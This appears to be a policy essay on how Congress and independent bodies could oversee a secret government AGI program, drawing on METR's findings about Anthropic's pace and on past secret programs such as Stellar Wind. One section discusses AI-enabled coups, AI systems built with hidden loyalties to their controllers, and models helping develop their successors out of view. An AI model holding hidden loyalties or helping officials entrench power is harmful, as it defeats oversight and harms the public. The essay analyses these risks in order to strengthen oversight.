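In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. In a reply with the same title that day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason for not publishing commercial secrets did not justify withholding them from a committee that would protect them.

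The basic argument for cleared oversight seems right, and the industry's own promises offer some precedent. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) cites the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies said they would share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. Anthropic can say the promise does not cover Byrne, because Britain's government is not its home government and a parliamentary committee is not a government. A small American nonprofit has therefore read evidence that Anthropic declined to give to a committee of elected legislators.

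### How much can happen between reports

Even an accurate report may come too late. According to METR, Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. If a secret AGI program moved at that speed, a yearly report to Congress would cover what used to be two years of progress.

If progress runs at twice its old pace, about a year's worth of progress at the old pace would happen in the 180 days before a president must justify keeping a covert action finding restricted. About the same amount would happen between briefings on controlled access programs, which must take place at least twice a year. The table shows the same calculation for METR's central estimate and for the lower and higher figures that would not have surprised METR.

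| Interval | Actual length | Earlier progress at 1.3 times the pace | At 2 times | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on restricted notice of a covert action | 180 days | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Delay before Congress saw the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard | 241 days | 10 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| Yearly report | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| CIA inspector general's interrogation review | 16 months | 21 months | 32 months | 48 months |

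These figures assume a steady pace. If the pace rose evenly from two to four times the old rate over a year, the yearly report would cover three years of progress at the old rate. METR saw no bottleneck slowing Anthropic, which makes further acceleration plausible, but its estimate comes from one company and from tasks that are easy to grade. Danger may not rise in proportion to benchmark scores, because a model could gain a dangerous ability in one training run after a year of uneventful ones.

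Shorter intervals would help, but tying notice to events would probably be better. Brinsa singles out one of the more useful dates METR obtained, the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. From then on, a model can help build its successor, even if the public never hears of it. The existing rule for controlled access programs requires notice before an agency moves a capability out of a program, so it would not cover this kind of internal use. Congress could require notice before most of a program's staff started using a new model, and before anyone used it to develop the next one. Without the second condition, managers could avoid giving notice by limiting the model to a small team.

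### When the overseers could gain from the system

The legislators who oversaw the A-12 would not have gained much personal power if the aircraft had flown. AGI could be different, because it might do the work of strategists, hackers and propagandists for whoever controlled it. The officials running a secret AGI program, and the president they served, could use it to strengthen their own positions. That would give them a much stronger motive to mislead overseers than protecting a budget or avoiding embarrassment.

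*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways this could go badly. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to them. People running an AI project could build the hidden loyalties described earlier into its systems. Or a few senior officials could keep for themselves the most powerful capabilities in areas such as weapons development and persuasion, and use them to accumulate power until they could seize the rest.

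Replacing government staff with AI systems could weaken oversight. James Comey and Robert Mueller were able to force changes to Stellar Wind in 2004 because the government needed them and their resignations would have been hard to hide. If AI systems did the legal analysis and ran the surveillance, a president would need fewer people who might refuse, and fewer employees would be in a position to call an inspector general's hotline.

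Some of the overseers could benefit too. A Speaker from the president's party might hope for help at the next election, or might fear crossing a president with such a system. The opposition's leaders would have better reasons to object, but they would have only an oral briefing, without notes or staff. They might also expect to win the White House and inherit the system, which could make them slower to demand limits on it. The inspector general would owe the job to the president. GAO would have the least to gain, but the agencies might not give it access.

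Some people might resist these temptations. Legislators of both parties would lose influence if a president no longer needed anyone's cooperation, which might unite them. Comey and Mueller objected to a Bush administration program even though Bush had appointed them. But the existing system relies heavily on a few informed people acting against their own side's interests, and an AGI program would give them more to lose by doing so.

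### Sharing the system more widely

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose reducing the danger by preventing any small group from having sole access to the system or sole knowledge of it. They want AI projects to adopt and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties, share information more widely and give several independent groups access to the most capable models. They also want governments to set principles for official use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

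The proposal to share access may be the most useful one for Congress. A committee with its own access to the system could ask it to search the program's records or criticize the executive's legal arguments, which would make up for some of the staff the committee lacks. Because the system could have a hidden loyalty, the committee would need to check its answers with a second model from a different developer.

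Security officials would object that every additional person or organization with access gives spies another target. METR's experience supports this objection. In 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case, but a foreign intelligence service would try harder to get into an organization that had seen inside a secret AGI program. Sharing the system's abilities also means more people could misuse them.

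The objection is strong for model weights and training methods but weaker for the other things an overseer needs to know. For example, an overseer who knew that two officials must approve any change to the system's instructions could check whether one of them had acted alone, and a spy would gain little from learning the rule. A summary of safety incidents might reveal weaknesses, but a committee could read it in a secure room, as it does other dangerous secrets.

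Overseers could use the model on the program's own computers, through accounts that limited what they could remove. To make it harder for managers to see what overseers asked it, Congress could have GAO keep the access logs and require managers to get GAO's permission to read them.

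## Whether informed officials can stand in for an informed public

Even if cleared overseers had full access and expert staff, the public could not tell how they were using either. Four earlier programs allow a rough comparison between the period when only insiders and a few overseers knew about them and the period after the public found out.

| Program | First overseers in Congress told | Public learned | Gap | Changes during the gap | Changes afterward |
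|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless surveillance | October 2001 | December 2005, from a newspaper | 50 months | President Bush narrowed it after Justice Department officials threatened to resign | The surveillance court began supervising it in January 2007, and Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 |
| CIA interrogation | September 2002 | September 2006, from President Bush, after partial press reports | 48 months | The Justice Department withdrew its legal support, then approved harsh methods again | President Obama limited interrogators to the Army's methods in January 2009 |
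| Phone records | December 2009 at the latest | June 2013, from Edward Snowden's leak | At least 42 months | Congress extended the law for four years | Congress ended bulk collection in June 2015 |
| Atomic bomb | February 1944 | August 1945, from President Truman | 18 months | Congress paid for it, and a few members toured Oak Ridge | Congress created a civilian agency and a joint committee in August 1946 |

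The gap for phone records could be much longer, because the collection began under Stellar Wind and it is unclear when a committee leader first heard about the collection. The gap would be almost 12 years if counted from the first Stellar Wind briefing. USA Today described a database of phone records in May 2006, but the government did not confirm it, and the collection continued.

During these gaps, most of the restraint came from lawyers inside the executive branch. The legislators who attended the briefings achieved little through them. Congress banned cruel treatment of prisoners in December 2005, but that followed public anger over photographs from Abu Ghraib, a military-run prison in Iraq.

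Publicity also worked slowly. After the public learned of each program, the main change took 12 months for the bomb, 13 for warrantless surveillance, 24 for phone records and 28 for interrogation. Publicity didn't always end the program, and the 2008 law gave parts of Stellar Wind a firmer legal basis. Few people think Roosevelt should have announced the bomb in 1944, so a long gap isn't always a failure.

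### Changes made in secret

The NSA once collected records of Americans' emails in bulk, as it did with phone calls. In July 2013, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall said they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that the email program was effective, and that the officials could not provide it. The program ended in 2011. The administration cited operational and resource reasons, so the senators may have had less influence than they thought. But this is probably the best-known case in which cleared legislators questioned the merits of a secret surveillance program shortly before it ended.

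The same two senators failed to stop the phone records program, despite having the same clearances and committee seats. Officials could cite cases in which they said the phone records had helped, and most of the committee seems to have believed them.

A second case involved the Gang of Eight. Time magazine reported in 2004 that the Bush administration had planned a covert CIA operation to help favored candidates in Iraq's coming election. Nancy Pelosi, by then the House minority leader, objected strongly, and the administration reportedly scaled the plan back. The following year Seymour Hersh wrote in The New Yorker that the administration had helped candidates anyway, using people outside the CIA. The White House denied this. If Hersh was right, Pelosi's objection stopped only the plan she knew about, and the administration helped the candidates by other means.

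Peter Hoekstra's complaint to President Bush also changed policy before the public knew, as did the CIA inspector general's review of interrogations. So secret oversight sometimes works.

### Why nobody can count the successes

The public knows about the email program because of Snowden's leak, and about Pelosi's objection because someone talked to Time. When overseers fix a problem quietly, insiders have less reason to contact a reporter, and no court or committee investigates. Failures are more likely to leave behind angry employees and injured people. The known cases are therefore biased toward failures, and the most successful secret oversight may never become public.

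Outsiders can't work out how often overseers succeed without knowing what share of successes and what share of failures become public. Suppose overseers examined 100 troubled programs and fixed 80, and outsiders heard about two of the successes and five of the 20 failures. The overseers would look incompetent. The public record would be the same if they had fixed only 20 programs and outsiders had heard about two of those and five of the 80 failures.

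This should make critics cautious about generalizing from Stellar Wind and the interrogation program, but it doesn't help defenders much, because failures can also stay hidden. The cases show how oversight broke down, for instance when a senator could not consult a lawyer, but they are less useful for estimating how often that happens.

Congress could reduce the problem by having GAO choose secret programs at random, perhaps five years after they closed, and read their oversight files. GAO could then publish how often overseers objected and how often anything changed, without naming the programs. The intelligence agencies would probably resist, as they have resisted GAO before.

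### Sagar's dilemma

The political theorist Rahul Sagar gave the best-known account of this difficulty in his 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*. He accepts that governments need secrets and asks who could make sure that officials keep them only for good reasons. The law professor Eric Posner goes through the argument in his review *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This*.

Sagar first considers judges as stand-ins for the public. They have often said they lack the training to second-guess soldiers and spies, and if they tried cases in secret, they might lose their reputation for neutrality. Congress has more political authority, but it depends on the executive branch for information, so officials can choose the facts that suit them. Even if legislators overcame this, the public would have to trust them to be diligent, just as it now has to trust the executive. The public can't distinguish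 an overseer who looked hard and found nothing wrong from one who never looked or one whom the agency won over.

According to *Secrets and Leaks*, Manosevitz's review in a CIA journal, Sagar considers leakers and the press more effective than courts or Congress at discovering questionable intelligence activities, partly because their disclosures push courts and Congress to act. This fits the surveillance and phone records cases well but fits the bomb poorly, since the government announced the bomb itself.

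Sagar has reservations about leaking because the people who leak and publish secrets are "neither elected by the people nor appointed by their representatives", and they may be wrong about what the public needs to know. Posner adds that, in Sagar's account, journalists can win prizes for disclosing secrets but face no punishment for disclosures that do more harm than good. Sagar still defends something like the existing contest, in which officials try to stop leaks, journalists try to publish them and neither side wins completely.

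Sagar also suggests that presidents could earn trust by bringing in people who do not share their partisan interests, as Roosevelt did when he made Henry Stimson, a Republican, secretary of war. Appointing Stimson may have reassured voters that Roosevelt was not using secrecy for party advantage, but it did not help legislators who wanted to know what they were funding. Stimson himself later persuaded Truman to stop asking about the bomb.

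The harm leaks do is also hard to measure. The legal scholar David Pozen argues that the government tolerates most leaks because it benefits from them, and notes that it almost never prosecutes leakers. In *Creaky Leviathan*, a reply to Pozen, Sagar attributes the lack of prosecutions more to legal, technical and political obstacles than to tolerance. Sagar also doubts that outsiders can judge the whole arrangement, because secrecy often prevents "a full accounting of the harm" that leaks cause. Sagar thinks people can at most decide whether particular results are tolerable.

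A secret AGI effort might not leak in time, or at all. Stellar Wind stayed out of the newspapers for four years although hundreds of people knew about it. A project that had a smaller staff and logged every file they opened could probably keep its secret longer. An engineer who leaked documents to a newspaper might also expose training methods that a rival could use.

### Deep and shallow secrets

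If outsiders can't check how well overseers work, it helps if people at least know there is something to oversee. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) proposes measuring this by a secret's depth, which depends on how many people know it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret is deepest when only a small group of similar officials knows of it.

The measures of how deep a secret is work better together than alone. The number of people cleared for Stellar Wind makes the program sound almost open, but most of them seem to have been insiders with similar jobs and duties. Telling one skeptical judge might have done more to make the secret shallower than clearing another hundred NSA analysts.

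The distinction comes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who used it in 1988 to analyze private disputes, such as those over contracts. Buyers can protect themselves, by investigating or walking away, only if they suspect that the seller is hiding something. The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson later applied the distinction to governments. Citizens who know that a secret exists can at least challenge the officials who keep it.

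Pozen concludes that there are many good arguments for state secrets, but that deep ones are much harder to justify. The 2026 framework for reviewing AI models shows the advantage of a shallow secret. Protect Democracy could sue for the framework because the group knew it existed, and the lawsuit then revealed its title and length. If the executive order had also been secret, outsiders would not have known what to ask for.

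The best objection is that the existence of a program can be its most valuable secret. Announcing in 1944 that the United States was spending heavily on an atomic bomb would have revealed to Germany and Japan that American scientists thought one could work. This applies less to AGI, because several companies openly say they are trying to build it. Officials would still have some reason to keep a government program quiet, since announcing it could alarm China and speed up a race. But China might well learn of a large program from its electricity use, chip orders and hiring, and would then know more about it than American voters.

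Knowing that a secret exists also does not guarantee that anyone can see it. For example, the surveillance court's opinion on Section 702 is overdue for release. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence granted EPIC's request for fast processing in October, then did not answer two emails asking about progress.

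### How much secrecy is worth defending?

Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor and former Pentagon lawyer, questions whether much of this secrecy is useful. In *Secrecy's End* (2021), she argues that the government classifies far too much, which harms democracy and even security, and proposes that most secrets expire automatically after ten years. In *Keeping the Wrong Secrets* (2022), she argues that the government worries too much about official secrets and too little about the ordinary data on Americans that adversaries can buy or steal.

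The history of the bomb gives this argument some support. In early 1945, the War Department was refusing to give any details to Representative Engel, a member of the subcommittee that funded the project. The secrecy rules did not stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs from passing information about the bomb's design to the Soviet Union during the same period.

Hathaway's criticism is most persuasive for routine classification. It is much less persuasive for the weights of a powerful AI model, which a thief could use immediately. A ten-year limit would also be useless for controlling an AGI program while it was running, because the important decisions would be long past by the time the records were released. It would help with the selection problem, however, because historians would see both successes and failures, not just what somebody had chosen to leak.

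#### The defenders' replies

Posner accepts most of Sagar's pessimism about oversight but does not see it as a reason for reform. In his view, if secrecy is necessary, the risk of abuse has to be accepted along with whatever security it brings, and outsiders cannot judge whether the risk is too great because so many of the harms and benefits are secret. In 2013 Posner thought the United States was still "a pretty safe place and a pretty free place", and that Snowden's disclosures had not revealed abuses like the spying on political opponents in the 1970s.

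Posner also identifies an assumption behind Sagar's position, that voters can see how much secrecy a president claims and punish excess at the polls, even if they don't know what the president does in secret. Under that assumption, a sensible president would keep only necessary secrets and set up safeguards to reassure people.

Voters could punish a president for claiming too much secrecy if the secret is shallow, meaning they know it exists but not what it contains. They can't do this if they don't suspect there is a secret. Judging officials by the general state of the country is also risky with AGI, because if officials used it to entrench themselves in power, voters might not see any sign of it until they had lost the ability to respond. A surveillance program, by comparison, can do limited harm for years before anyone notices and then be cut back.

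Jack Goldsmith, now a Harvard law professor, is more optimistic about oversight. He led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel when it challenged parts of Stellar Wind. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that a large network of courts, legislators, government lawyers, inspectors general, journalists and advocacy groups watched the president after September 11. In his view, they pushed the government to change some policies and made others more legitimate by accepting them.

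The CIA inspector general's review fits this account, since cleared investigators wrote it and the ACLU then sued to get it. But the example also limits what Goldsmith's argument can justify, because much of the network consisted of people without clearances, who needed public information to work from. A deeply secret AGI effort would still have government lawyers, an inspector general and a few legislators, but journalists and advocacy groups would not know to investigate it.

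### Publishing rules and totals

The government can acknowledge a program, publish its rules and report totals while keeping individual operations secret. Surveillance already works partly this way. Since 2015 the law has required the Director of National Intelligence to publish yearly figures on the main surveillance powers.

Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans' information in Section 702 data fell about 90 percent, from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025. An ordinary reader can see from these figures that something changed and ask why, without learning any target's name.

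The totals don't show whether the change was good. A critic of warrantless searches would probably see the fall as progress. Staff at the government's privacy watchdog thought it might mean that FBI agents had become too hesitant and could miss threats. To decide between these views, someone would have to read a sample of the searches and of the cases in which agents decided not to search.

A total can also mislead, depending on what officials choose to count. In its public report for 2012, the Justice Department said it had applied to the surveillance court 212 times for business records. Some of those applications were for the phone records of millions of people, though a reader might reasonably have pictured a few hundred investigations. Later reports are more useful because they include estimates of how many people the government targets, as well as the number of orders.

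Even honest officials can miscount, as the Justice Department's inspector general found when he compared the FBI's figures on national security letters with its case files. An auditor with a security clearance therefore needs to check the totals. The rules also need to include courts' and government lawyers' interpretations of the law, which were the part of Section 215 that stayed secret.

### The Privacy Board

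The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, comes closest to combining access to classified information with public reporting. It is supposed to have five members and needs three to conduct official business.

In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. A majority of its members concluded that the law did not authorize the program. They also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The Board was able to publish these findings without releasing the underlying case files. But Edward Snowden had already made the program public, so the report does not show that the Board would have exposed it.

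The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has often been too weak to do this work. During Obama's first term it had no working membership, and the Federation of American Scientists wrote that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board". It lost its quorum again in 2017, but first finished a classified report on the CIA, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

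In early 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one Republican, Beth Williams, who had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May, although the statute doesn't expressly limit the president's power to remove members. Walton inferred a limit from the Board's purpose, because otherwise the Board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

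Less than six weeks later, on July 1, the D.C. Circuit suspended the ruling, finding that the government would probably win because the statute did not clearly protect the members, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The court also followed the Supreme Court's view that returning a dismissed official to power during a lawsuit risks more harm than keeping the official out (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

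The members' position has since weakened. In 2026 the Supreme Court decided the Slaughter case, which Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* describes as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The Board's case was apparently still undecided on November 13, when James (2026) argued in the Brennan Center's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the court should side with the dismissed members. A victory alone would do little to restore the Board. Felten's term has run out, so if only LeBlanc returned, the Board would have two members, one short of a quorum.

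#### One member and a staff

The Board still publishes staff reports under rules that a full quorum adopted in October 2024. In April 2026, when Section 702 was about to expire, one of these reports called the surveillance valuable and said recent reforms had improved compliance. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", a play on the Board's initials. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that nobody should take it seriously.

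Williams has defended the Board's work by pointing out that it once had only two members, both Democrats. LeBlanc replied, in an interview with Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers*, that the Board cannot conduct board-level business without a quorum. The Board's staff can be critical of the agencies they review. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, a later staff report found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and did little to guide how the bureau used its resources.

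Still, Williams also published an op-ed urging Congress to renew Section 702. She may have been right about its value, but she was the only member, so readers who wanted to know whether the staff had looked hard for abuses had no dissent to consult. A report by several members from both parties can at least show where people who read the same secret files disagreed.

### The same approach for an AGI program

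Under this approach, the government would acknowledge an AGI program and publish the rules on who could give the system orders, which tests it had to pass and who could delay its use. Model weights, training methods and security plans would stay secret. A yearly report could count serious safety incidents, exceptions to the testing rules and notices sent to Congress. Officials running the existing federal review could start by publishing how many models they had delayed or rejected.

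Totals would probably be less informative for AGI than for surveillance. The FBI makes thousands of similar searches, so trends in the totals are informative. An AGI program might make only a few decisions that mattered, such as whether to let a model help design its successor. A report of zero safety incidents could mean that the system was safe or that the monitoring was poor. The published rules would therefore matter more, as would a signed statement from cleared reviewers on whether managers had followed them, and any dissents.

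Those reviewers would need better protection than the Privacy Board has had. After the Slaughter decision, Congress may be unable to stop a president from firing them, but it controls the program's money and could bar spending on new training runs whenever the reviewing board lacked a quorum. A president could still empty the board, but the program would then have to pause until the Senate confirmed new members.
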